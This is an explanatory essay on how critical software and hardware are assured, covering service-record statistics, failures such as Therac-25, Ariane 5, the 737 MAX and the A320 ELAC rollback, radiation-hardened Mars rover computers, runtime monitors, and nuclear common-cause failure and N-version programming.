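Rushby's formula multiplies the chance that a program is imperfect by the chance that an imperfect one fails. Nuclear regulators typically assume that the software is imperfect and ask for enough random tests to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which takes about 4,600 tests without a failure at 99% confidence. Aviation relies entirely on making imperfection unlikely. Rushby suggests combining the two approaches. If nuclear regulators accepted that good development leaves only a 1 in 10 chance of imperfection, they could reach the same overall figure by testing that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, which takes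 about 460 tests.

Suppose engineers are 99% sure a program is perfect, and it then runs for n hours without a failure. It can fail in the next n hours only if it is imperfect (a 1 in 100 chance), survived the first n hours anyway (chance x), and fails in the second n hours (chance 1 − x). Since x(1 − x) is never more than a quarter, the chance of failure in the next n hours is at most about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 2 for someone who has only the record.

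A service record quickly reveals programs that fail often, but a flaw that shows up once in a billion hours can go unnoticed through decades of service. Only knowledge of the design can give reason to think such a flaw is unlikely, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

Nobody has measured the 99% figure, so it is the weak point. Rushby's later slides assume it, but in 2011 he thought the chance of Level A software being imperfect might be only 1 in 10,000. Even a program that meets its requirements perfectly can be unsafe if those requirements are wrong, and DO-178C's checks can miss errors in the requirements.

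Rushby thinks the number is easier to justify for simple programs. Engineers can add a small *monitor* that watches a complicated program and raises an alarm if it breaks a basic safety rule, so that other systems ignore the program's output. If the main program fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, dangerous failures that the monitor misses should happen no more than about once in 10 million hours.

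### What has to stay the same

This arithmetic depends on four conditions, which apply to any service record, including that of an AI model whose users keep changing what they ask.

The record must belong to the same version of the product, and the product must work in the same conditions as before. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical to the past mix, because a single new input can be enough to cause failures. In their example, engineers put some software into maintenance mode by entering a particular combination of inputs, and in that mode it stops doing its normal job. The maintainers leave those sessions out of the operating record because they aren't normal use. A new customer, unaware of this mode, then installs the software in a system that occasionally produces the same combination.

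Sometimes nobody knows which conditions matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developers were sure it didn't depend on GPS signals, which they had deliberately avoided using. The software soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

The *demands must be independent*, so that what happens on one occasion does not affect the next. Computers often carry something over. Linux, a widely used operating system, deliberately keeps the old contents of part of its memory when the machine restarts, because it uses them to generate random numbers. The hours after a restart are therefore not fully independent of the hours before it.

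Finally, people must *notice every failure* and not count false alarms. Butler and Finelli point out that checking whether an answer is correct can take much longer than producing it. If users miss half of the failures, a record may look clean only because the failures went unnoticed.

Ladkin and Littlewood apply these conditions to a customer who wants to use an existing operating system for a critical job. The customer has logged about 100 million hours without a relevant failure, more than twice what the claim needs even at 99% confidence. But the operating system's behaviour may depend on everything that has happened since startup. No two runs are the same, and the logs cover only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Ladkin and Littlewood could not see how the customer could show that the new use matched the old.

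Past performance is easier to extrapolate for bridges and engines than for digital systems. If a beam holds ten tonnes, it will hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000) that with digital systems it is usually impossible to extrapolate even to a similar context, because a small change in input can make a program follow a completely different path.

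### Proven parts in new settings

Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, which killed at least three of them. The company had reused software from earlier models, including the Therac-20, which had separate protective circuits that blocked the beam if the machine was set up wrongly. The designers of the Therac-25 left most of that job to the software.

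The software had a timing flaw. If an operator quickly corrected a mistake on the screen, part of the program could miss the correction, and the machine could fire a powerful beam without the equipment meant to spread it out. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, reported that the Therac-20 had the same flaw, but there it had only blown fuses, which nobody had traced to the software. Two conditions had failed. The designers had changed the software's surroundings by removing the protective circuits, and the old record looked clean only because people had not noticed the failures in it.

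Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up less than 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996. Its guidance units used software from Ariane 4, which had flown successfully for years. One calculation converted a number related to the rocket's sideways speed into a format that could not hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 4 never gained sideways speed fast enough to reach that limit, but Ariane 5 did, and the software shut down. The backup unit ran the same program and had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

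The engineers had reused the unit because its version was unchanged, but the conditions were different. Testing it on a simulated Ariane 5 flight path would have revealed the error on the ground, but they had not done so.

Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a new variant of an aircraft that airlines had flown since 1968, but the product had changed. The MAX's larger engines affected its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a single faulty sensor on each flight triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

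Earlier 737s had no MCAS, so their fifty years of service were no evidence about it. Boeing had used a system of the same name on a military tanker, but that version compared two sensors. Crew reporting also failed the day before the first crash, when another crew met the same fault on the same aircraft and recovered, but left important symptoms out of their written report. The aircraft took off again the next morning with the faulty sensor.

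In all three cases a careful engineer could in principle have asked what was new. Rare flaws in unchanged software are harder to find. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. According to *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, one unit had sent false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, and two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart had fooled the flight control software. Australian investigators found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. The 3/n bound for a clean record of that length is about one failure in 9 million hours, so the accident was consistent with an excellent record.

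### The A320 software reversal

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board records.

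JetBlue's technicians traced the fault to one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that make it pitch and roll. They replaced it, and the new one passed its tests. The NTSB's early notes suggested that the drop probably happened while control was switching between ELACs, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. Airbus then tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except a *single-event upset*, in which one energetic particle flips a bit in a chip. The affected computers ran a recent software standard called L104.

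On 28 November, Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation could alter data that the flight controls need to work properly. The same day, EASA and the FAA issued emergency orders requiring each affected aircraft to return to the previous standard, L103+, before its next flight. Airlines could still make up to three flights without passengers to get an aircraft to where mechanics could do the work. The regulators feared that in the worst case the fault could move the elevators hard enough to break the aircraft.

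The orders covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly 60% of the A320 family in service. Most only had to go back to the old software, but about 1,000 of the oldest also needed a hardware change. American Airlines had finished all but four of its 209 affected aircraft by the next morning. Avianca, with 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets for flights up to 8 December. Jetstar and All Nippon Airways each cancelled about 90 flights. By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting.

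Nobody has publicly established why L104 was vulnerable, or even that a particle caused the incident. The University of Surrey found Airbus's mention of intense solar radiation "somewhat puzzling", because radiation at that altitude was normal on 30 October. SIDC notes that the Sun emitted no burst of energetic protons that day, and thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, noted that EASA had told airlines to "replace or modify" the computers, which left it unclear whether the hardware or the software was the weak point. He thought it possible that L104 took some new action in a situation that corrupted data could mimic.

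Daniels (2026), who helped write DO-178C, suspects in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked its own protection, such as storing three copies of critical data. He thinks airliners use ordinary chips and probably suffer flipped bits fairly often, so most of their software must already cope with them. That makes it surprising that L104 caused an upset so soon after its release.

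The NTSB published its preliminary report on 29 January 2026. Its investigators had watched Thales, which makes the ELACs, examine the JetBlue computers at the company's site in France. The NTSB's account gives no cause and describes the investigation as ongoing. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) still described the malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

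### Keeping the previous version ready

Regulators could act without knowing the cause because they had one known incident with L104, a plausible mechanism, and a previous version that Airbus believed was free of the weakness. The service record of L103+ could not have proved that it met the one-in-a-billion target, but regulators only needed to judge whether it was safer than L104, which takes much less evidence.

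The reversal was also cheap, at least for aircraft that could still run the old software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 American aircraft needed the change and that each would take three hours of labour, costing $255. It had no figure for parts. Airlines could move that quickly because L103+ was already approved, mechanics could load it onto most of the existing computers, and regulators could ground any aircraft that didn't have it. The oldest aircraft had received new hardware along with L104, so going back meant reinstalling their old hardware too.

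The update was designed to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. By going back, airlines gave up whatever protection it provided to remove a danger that regulators considered worse. The July 2026 order allows airlines to install later ELAC standards besides L103+, though not L104 on the affected aircraft, so L103+ need not be the permanent replacement.

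A new version quickly builds a service record in a large fleet, but every aircraft also carries any flaw in that version. If 6,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, they log about 1.5 million hours in a month, a record that a small fleet would need years to match. If Airbus had released L104 to a few hundred aircraft first, the flaw might have taken longer to appear, but the reversal would have disrupted far fewer flights.

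If radiation was the trigger, the length of the record matters less than the conditions airlines flew in. On 11 November, two weeks after the JetBlue incident and before the recall, a solar storm briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times its normal level. Hours flown in quiet conditions are weak evidence of how a computer would behave in a storm like that.

Older versions of the ELAC have not always been safe to return to. In 2003 the FAA ordered airlines to replace computers running the L80 standard with L81, and it later decided that newer standards must replace the ones it had required, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. An airline that kept L80 as its fallback would have had a version with a long record and a known fault. To keep a fallback usable, somebody has to check whether it also has each fault discovered later.

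## Radiation-hardened processors and the faster chips they check

The energetic particles that Airbus suspected in the JetBlue incident are much more common in space, where little or no atmosphere stops them. The main computer of Curiosity, a NASA rover that has worked on Mars since 2012, has about one flipped bit per Martian day, according to Verma, Nash and colleagues in *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover*. Spacecraft designers can choose a slow chip that withstands radiation or a fast one that doesn't, but on Perseverance, JPL uses both for one job.

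### What radiation does to a chip

Single-event upsets do the least harm. A particle passing through silicon knocks electrons loose, and the stray charge flips a bit. The chip is undamaged, and rewriting the bit corrects the error. A flipped bit in a photograph changes the brightness of one pixel, but a flipped bit in a program can crash the computer.

A *latch-up* is a short circuit. Neighbouring transistors form an unintended switch that normally stays off. A particle can turn it on, and current then flows until somebody cuts the power. If that takes too long, the chip may burn out.

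*Accumulated dose* damages a chip over years. Particles knock charge loose, and some of it stays trapped in the chip's insulating layers, so the transistors gradually start to leak current. Engineers measure dose in krad, a unit of absorbed energy. Half a krad received all at once would kill many people without medical care, while a chip for deep space may have to withstand 100 krad over its lifetime.

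Manufacturers can harden a chip by changing how they make it. Elektronikpraxis' *Microchip übernimmt Technologie zur Strahlungshärtung von Chips* (2026) describes HARDSIL, a process that adds structures to the silicon so that ordinary circuits resist radiation without a complete redesign. The other approach is to change the circuit and keep the usual manufacturing process. The LEON2-FT, a processor design from the European Space Agency, tolerates upsets without losing data and needs no special manufacturing, according to ESA's *Microprocessors*. Designers commonly protect data this way by storing each bit in three places and taking the majority value.

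Error correction protects memory with extra *check bits*. Take a group of seven bits, with data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. The computer sets each check bit so that a certain set of positions contains an even number of 1s:

- check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

If a particle flips the bit in position 6, checks 2 and 4 fail. Adding 2 and 4 gives the position of the wrong bit, and the computer flips it back. This scheme can't correct two flips in the same group, so the computer has to keep reading through its memory and correcting single flips before a second one occurs.

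All of these methods reduce performance. Extra copies and checks use space and power, and every new design needs long testing for a small market. Nash, Verma and colleagues write in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* that difficulty, cost and engineering compromises have left hardened computers decades behind modern ones.

### From a 1997 desktop chip to Mars

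The PowerPC 750 went on sale in 1997, and Apple's first computers to use it ran at 233 or 266 MHz. BAE Systems licensed the design from IBM and re-engineered it as the RAD750, the chip in the Perseverance rover's main computers. The first version runs at 110 to 132 MHz, about half the speed of the original. It withstands 200 krad of radiation and is immune to latch-up, according to BAE Systems' *RAD750® radiation-hardened PowerPC microprocessor* (2025). A later version with smaller circuits reaches 200 MHz and withstands 1,000 krad.

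The RAD750 first flew in 2005, on three spacecraft that included the comet probe Deep Impact and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. The commercial design it was based on was already eight years old. That design was 23 years old when Perseverance took off in 2020, and it is 29 now. Hardening and testing account for the first eight years of that lag. It kept growing because NASA had no hardened chip that was much faster and had a comparable flight record.

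The phone chip in Perseverance's base station for the Ingenuity helicopter is a Snapdragon 801 from 2014. Verma and colleagues compare the two computers:

| | Main computer (RAD750) | Helicopter base station (Snapdragon 801) |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 133 MHz | 2.36 GHz |
| Cores | 1 | 4 |
| Memory | 128 MB, with error correction | 1.55 GB, without error correction |
| Operating system | VxWorks, built for strict deadlines | Linux |
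| Simulated upsets per day | 13, corrected | 4,313, uncorrected |

The phone chip's clock is about 18 times faster, and its four cores together run about 71 times as many cycles per second. The chip also does more work per cycle, which helps explain why JPL estimates that it is more than 100 times faster overall.

The simulated 4,313 upsets per day probably overstate the problem on Mars, because the simulation assumed conditions close to the worst in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above Earth. In the same paper, Verma and colleagues expect only about ten upsets in 24 hours of continuous running, even when the Sun is most active. At that rate, only about one three-minute calculation in 50 would have a bit flip, compared with about nine flips per calculation at the simulated rate. JPL's first trials on Mars, in 2023, found radiation errors to be infrequent, which fits the lower figure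 much better.

### NASA's replacement

NASA has been trying to replace this generation of processors for about 15 years. *High Performance Spacecraft Computing (HPSC)*, an older NASA page, dates the project's introduction to October 2011. NASA asked for new proposals in 2021, and in August 2022 it chose Microchip Technology, an American chip maker, to design and deliver a processor over three years. The contract has a fixed price of $50 million, and Microchip also spends its own money on development. According to JPL, the target was at least 100 times the computing capacity of current spaceflight computers.

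NASA once expected the first processors in early 2025, according to its *High Performance Spaceflight Computing*. Microchip sent the final design to the factory in mid-2025 and had its first chips some months later, according to The Brighter Side of News' *NASA’s HPSC chip transforms how spacecraft navigate, land, and explore*.

JPL began testing the chips in February 2026, exposing them to radiation, extreme temperatures and shocks, and running landing scenarios from real NASA missions on them. JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026), published that May, reported indications that the processor has 500 times the performance of the hardened chips now in use, five times the contract's target. If the phone chip is about 100 times faster than a RAD750, the new processor would be roughly five times faster than the phone chip, though the two comparisons may use different tests.

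The new processor has not yet flown. Microchip announced on 27 October 2026 that the chip had withstood 200 krad and passed a latch-up test, and that selected customers were evaluating it, according to EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor*. NASA says space qualification will follow the tests but gives no date.

Microchip sells the processor in two versions. It rates the hardened one, for high orbits and deep space, at 100 krad, half the figure for the slower RAD750. Microchip's *PIC64 HPSC Series* lists the other, for satellites in low Earth orbit, at 50 krad. The low-orbit version meets a qualification standard for ordinary commercial chips, while the hardened one has to meet a stricter space standard.

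Other companies may shorten the lag further. In July 2026 Intel showed Starfire, a space-grade chip for the US government based on its 2026 laptop processor (James, 2026, *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC*). If Starfire flies within a few years, it will be far closer to current technology than the RAD750 has ever been. But it would have no record in space, so cautious mission planners would have a reason to wait.

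### Ordinary chips that outvote each other

Some operators fly several ordinary processors instead of hardened ones. SpaceX did this with Dragon, the capsule that began carrying cargo to the International Space Station in 2012. Dragon has three flight computers, each with a pair of ordinary processors that do the same calculations. If the two disagree, that computer restarts while the others keep running.

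Suppose each of three computers has a chance p of giving a wrong answer in a given hour. A majority vote goes wrong only if at least two of them fail in the same hour:

P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

If p is 1 in 1,000, the vote fails about three times in a million hours. During Dragon's first regular supply flight, in October 2012, one of its computers dropped out after a suspected radiation hit. It restarted, but the mission team did not resynchronize it with the others because two computers were enough.

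The calculation assumes that the computers fail independently. That is reasonable for upsets, because a particle usually strikes one computer at a time. It is wrong for a programming error that all the copies share, as happened with the two guidance units on Ariane 5. It is also wrong for accumulated dose, which wears out every copy at about the same rate. Redundant ordinary chips therefore suit short missions and low orbits, where the dose is small, better than a ten-year trip to an outer planet.

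### How Perseverance learned to find itself

On Perseverance, JPL gave one demanding task to the phone chip and had the hardened computer decide whether to accept the answer.

The task is to work out where the rover is. Perseverance tracks its movement by comparing successive camera images, but small errors add up, so its software increases the estimated uncertainty in its position by 5% of the distance driven. If the comparison fails, the software uses 50% for that stretch. During a 656-metre drive in early 2023, the uncertainty grew to 33 metres.

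Human planners mark dangerous areas on a map made from orbital images, and the software enlarges those areas by the current uncertainty in the rover's position. On one drive the enlarged areas blocked every route, and the rover stopped after 14 metres. Someone on Earth then had to match the rover's pictures to the map and send back its true position, which could take a day or more. Perseverance had never driven for more than three Martian days without such help.

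In the new method, called Mars Global Localization, the rover takes five overlapping pairs of pictures after a drive. The software turns them into an overhead view and slides it across the orbital map until it finds the best match. JPL tested the software on 264 panoramas that specialists had already matched by hand. Its answers were off by 0.36 metres on average, and 99% were within 0.93 metres. The main computer would need at least ten times as long as the phone chip and doesn't have the half-gigabyte of memory that the software can use.

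**Keeping errors contained.** The team first built a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the phone chip's system where a faulty program cannot harm anything outside it. They tested it with deliberately destructive programs, including one that tried to erase the files. In July 2023 they showed that the sandbox worked on Mars, and in September they ran the real software there on old pictures without using the result.

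The separation also made the phone chip's software easier to improve. JPL makes significant changes to the rover's main software at most once a year, after a formal and very cautious approval process. Changes to the phone chip's software need only the team's approval, so the team can safely make them monthly.

The phone chip calculates the rover's position, restarts to clear its memory, and calculates the position again. Each calculation takes up to three minutes, and the restart takes a minute and a half. Every file has a *checksum*, a short number computed from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if any bit does. The main computer accepts the result only if the checksums are right and the two answers match. It also rejects an answer that would move the rover's estimated position too far or that is based on a poor match with the map.

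On 16 December 2024 the team ran the whole procedure on Mars for the first time, again without using the result. It stopped at the first picture because of a checksum error, which the team suspected was caused by an upset. On 24 January 2025 the procedure ran to the end. Both answers were very accurate, but the software rejected them because they differed by 1 mm.

The difference did not matter for navigation, since one pixel of the map covers 25 cm. But small errors kept appearing across six runs, which an occasional particle could not easily explain. The team began to suspect that radiation had permanently damaged the memory. Each bit in this kind of memory is a tiny capacitor that holds a charge for a 1 and none for a 0. The charge leaks away, so the chip usually rewrites every bit about 15 times a second. Years of radiation make some capacitors leak faster, until they lose their charge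 before the next rewrite.

In June 2025 the team wrote patterns into a gigabyte of the memory and read them back after delays of up to 30 seconds. The test found 15 faulty locations, many of which failed each time. Every faulty bit had turned into a 0, as would happen with a leaking capacitor. By July a repeat of the test found 27 weak bits. The damage also accounted for some previously unexplained errors from Ingenuity's flights.

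To work around the known weak bits, the team wrote a small program that claims and holds the blocks of memory containing them, so that no other program can use those blocks. It worked in one of its first three trials, held that August. The successful run set aside 29 blocks, and later tests of the remaining memory found no errors. After the team reduced the amount of memory the program requested, it worked in three trials out of three.

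New weak bits kept appearing, however, so the team still could not require exact agreement. Nash and colleagues had found that a weak bit usually changes the final position by less than 1 cm, because most of the memory holds pixels and the match depends on many thousands of them. The team therefore now counts two answers as the same if their positions and uncertainties agree within 10 cm. This comparison runs on the hardened computer. The team added it as a small patch to the software already running, because the full update process takes months or years.

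On 2 February 2026 Perseverance drove 159 metres by itself and used the method for the first time in regular operations. The first attempt failed because of a corrupted picture. The software tried again, and the next two results were identical. The main computer then shifted its estimate of the rover's position by 1.27 metres and reduced the uncertainty from 8.4 metres to 1.5. The method worked again on 16 February without a retry.

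The strict rule had been a nuisance, but it revealed damaged memory that a 10 cm tolerance would probably have hidden. The looser rule is safe only because the team had by then learned what the errors looked like. Restarting clears a flipped bit but doesn't repair a weak one, so a weak bit could in principle spoil both calculations in the same way, and the two wrong answers would agree and pass the check. Setting aside the known weak bits makes this less likely, and limiting how far the estimate can move reduces the harm if it happens.

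### Letting a simple part overrule a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed a general version of this arrangement in the 1990s and named it *Simplex*. A complex controller normally runs the system while a simple one stands by, and a small decision program switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state it could not recover from. Engineers need strong evidence only for the simple controller and the decision program. In 2001 Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which had new normal flight controls and a backup that used control rules from the older 747.

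Suppose a complicated program is driving a train towards the end of a track at 20 metres per second. The train can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 20²/2 = 200 metres to stop. If the decision program checks once a second, the complicated program could speed the train up to 21 metres per second and cover 20.5 metres before the next check. Stopping from that speed takes another 21²/2 = 220.5 metres, so the decision program must apply the brakes if the end of the track is less than 241 metres away. It needs only the train's speed, distance and braking power, not any information about how the complicated program works.

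Aviation engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a standard for its use in drones, F3269, in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. The standard describes a system that combines a monitor of the kind Rushby recommends with a switch that hands control to one or more recovery functions. The American F-16 fighter has a system of this type. It continually calculates whether an automatic climb would still clear the ground, and takes over and climbs just before it would be too late. The US Air Force credits it with saving several pilots.

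Spacecraft designers are adopting similar divisions. Military Embedded Systems' *Hybrid space architectures* describes systems that separate a high-assurance part from a high-performance part so that a failure in one does not spread to the other. Designers can then update the fast part as commercial technology improves without re-examining the assurance evidence for the rest each time.

This works only if checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as it is with sorting. A simple method may need about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million numbers, and a faster one about 20 million. Checking the order of the result takes 999,999 comparisons, plus a check that no number is missing. An engineer can therefore let a fast but unproven program do the sorting, and use the simple method only when the check fails. Machine-written proofs are also much easier to check than to find.

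Mars Global Localization only partly meets this condition. Comparing two answers is easy, but producing the second takes as much work as the first. JPL can run the calculation twice because the phone chip is so fast. Repeating a calculation also catches only random errors, such as those from radiation. If the matching method were wrong about some kind of terrain, both runs would make the same mistake. The evidence against such a flaw comes from the 264 test panoramas and the limits that the main computer applies. The condition is even harder to meet for advice in words, and therefore for Bengio and colleagues' proposal to check AI agents' actions with an AI predictor.

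The system must also have a safe fallback it can reach in time. If Perseverance rejects an answer, it keeps its old estimate and larger uncertainty and, if necessary, waits for people on Earth, as rovers had always done. The worst likely result is a lost day. Neither the fallback nor the check that triggers it can depend on whatever has failed. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a monitor that read only the faulty sensor would have approved each of MCAS's commands.

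A spacecraft landing on Mars has no such fallback. The descent takes about seven minutes, the spacecraft cannot stop halfway, and a radio signal may take longer than that to reach Earth. The computer controlling the descent has to be both fast and reliable, so a faster hardened processor is still worth having even after the success of the phone chip.

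## Analog controls in nuclear plants and the fear of shared failure

Unlike a spacecraft landing on Mars, a nuclear reactor can easily be put into a safe state. Neutron-absorbing control rods can stop the chain reaction in seconds, and pumps then carry away the heat the fuel still produces. The *reactor protection system* starts this shutdown, called a *trip*, automatically when a reading such as pressure leaves its permitted range. In much of the American fleet, analog circuits still trigger it.

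### From a pressure sensor to the control rods

A plant's ordinary controls constantly make small adjustments to keep it running steadily. The protection system is separate and adjusts nothing. Once it starts a shutdown, it carries the shutdown to completion, according to the National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a study from the US National Academies.

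In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type, if the main pumps lose power, less water flows past the fuel, so the water gets hotter and expands, and the pressure rises. Four sensors measure that pressure, and each feeds its own *channel*, a separate chain of equipment. In every channel, a circuit compares the signal with a fixed limit and switches when the pressure exceeds it. If at least two of the four channels have switched, voting logic cuts the current to the electromagnets holding the control rods above the core, and the rods drop in under their own weight.

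The two-out-of-four rule guards against both missed alarms and false ones. A single channel that raises a false alarm cannot stop the reactor, and a single channel that misses high pressure leaves three others to catch it. Technicians can also take one channel out for testing while the other three vote. If each channel has a chance p of failing when needed, the reactor fails to trip only when at least three channels fail together:

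P(no trip) = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 4p³

If p is 1 in 1,000, that is about 4 in a billion. Plants are also designed so that any accident should set off at least two different signals. A loss of flow, for example, shows up as both high temperature and high pressure. If the control rods don't work, a second system can inject a neutron-absorbing liquid.

The National Research Council called the speed and accuracy that nuclear plants need "relatively modest" and well within the reach of analog or digital equipment. Analog systems had performed satisfactorily, and the main worry was that they were aging and spare parts were becoming scarce. Digital equipment keeps its calibration better, can test itself and gives operators more information. But a reactor gains almost nothing from a faster trip computer, so the older technology is good enough at its central task, unlike a slow chip on a Mars lander.

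### Four copies of one mistake

The formula assumes that the channels fail independently. A *common-cause failure* is one fault that disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. If 1 in 100 channel failures had a cause that affected all four channels, such as a technician making the same mistake in setting every limit, the chance of a failed trip would be at least 1 in 100,000. That is 2,500 times the formula's figure, and adding a fifth or sixth channel would barely change that chance.

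American regulators have worried about such failures since the 1960s. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to check their designs for them. Its 1971 design rules required manufacturers to use *diversity* where practical, meaning different equipment or different operating principles for the same job.

Software makes the problem worse because every copy contains the same programming errors, as on Ariane 5. All four channels measure the same reactor, so an unusual condition that triggers an error in one will probably reach the others at the same time. If every software failure is shared, four channels protect against software failures no better than one does.

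Analog systems worry regulators less because they contain no software and combine fewer functions, as Dorman (2022), then the NRC's top staff official, told the agency's commissioners in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) adds that most digital systems are too complex to test fully, so a defect can go undetected. A shared error could also start safety equipment when it isn't needed, which can disrupt a plant that was running normally.

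### Twenty-seven programs for one job

One possible remedy is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs for the same job and the results go to a vote. By the 1980s Airbus was using two programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310. If the teams' mistakes were independent, voting would make already rare errors far rarer.

The computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set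 of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

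Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Others had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which happens when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but they handled only one of the two cases. The shared faults occurred at both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

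Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on about 700 tests in a million on average, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to add the extra programs but would have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

The experiment started a long argument with Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. They objected that the programs were small class projects, developed casually, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They believed a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

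Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued against counting identical faults, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases and also found that failures were not independent.

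The evidence on independence favors Knight and Leveson, since NASA repeated their result. It is less clear how much diversity helps in industry. Knight and Leveson stressed that their finding concerned one small problem, and that hardly anyone had compared diversity with spending the same money on testing or formal verification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with programs written by 23 AI models, and voting again improves reliability on average.

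Knight and Leveson suggested following the practice of hardware engineers, who identify how parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make designs differ. Nuclear regulators had already begun to ask for something similar.

### Assuming that the software fails

In July 1993 the NRC's commissioners approved a policy for digital protection systems. Applicants had to work out what would happen if the software failed in every channel at once during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed another way to perform it that was unlikely to fail for the same reason. The control room also needed displays and manual controls that did not depend on the digital system.

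In the failed-pump example, engineers would assume that all four channels froze and then ask whether anything else would stop the reactor in time. They could use realistic estimates instead of worst-case ones, because the NRC considered such a failure too unlikely to be part of the normal design basis. An operator pressing a button could count as the backup if there was enough time. Otherwise the plant needed an automatic backup, which could be of lower grade than the protection system. Allowing a lower grade mattered because safety-grade equipment can cost ten times as much as the commercial equivalent.

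NRC reviewers apply the policy through *Branch Technical Position 7-19*. John Connelly, an engineering manager at the plant operator Exelon, objected that it treated a shared software failure as certain. Applicants could avoid this assumption only by showing diversity within the system or a sufficiently simple design, according to Nuclear Energy Insider's *US operator urges faster changes to I&C rules holding back digitization*. Connelly thought the assumption contradicted operators' experience.

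The NRC's assumption is hard to replace with a reliable failure rate. Even if 90 reactors ran identical software and each tripped once a year, they would need about 50 years to collect the 4,600 failure-free demands that support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 demands. Simulated demands would be quicker, but they would have to resemble real accidents closely. The weakness of the NRC's assumption is that it covers the new system's worst failure but not how often the ageing analog system fails, and a plant that gives up on the new system keeps the old one's risks.

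The policy changed slowly. In 2009 the NRC reaffirmed it after the industry argued that risk calculations could remove the need for backups. In 2018, after more than three years and 50 public meetings, the agency made it easier for plants to justify less critical digital changes, according to *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group. In its *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020), the group warned plants not to use the easier assessment to replace a reactor protection system.

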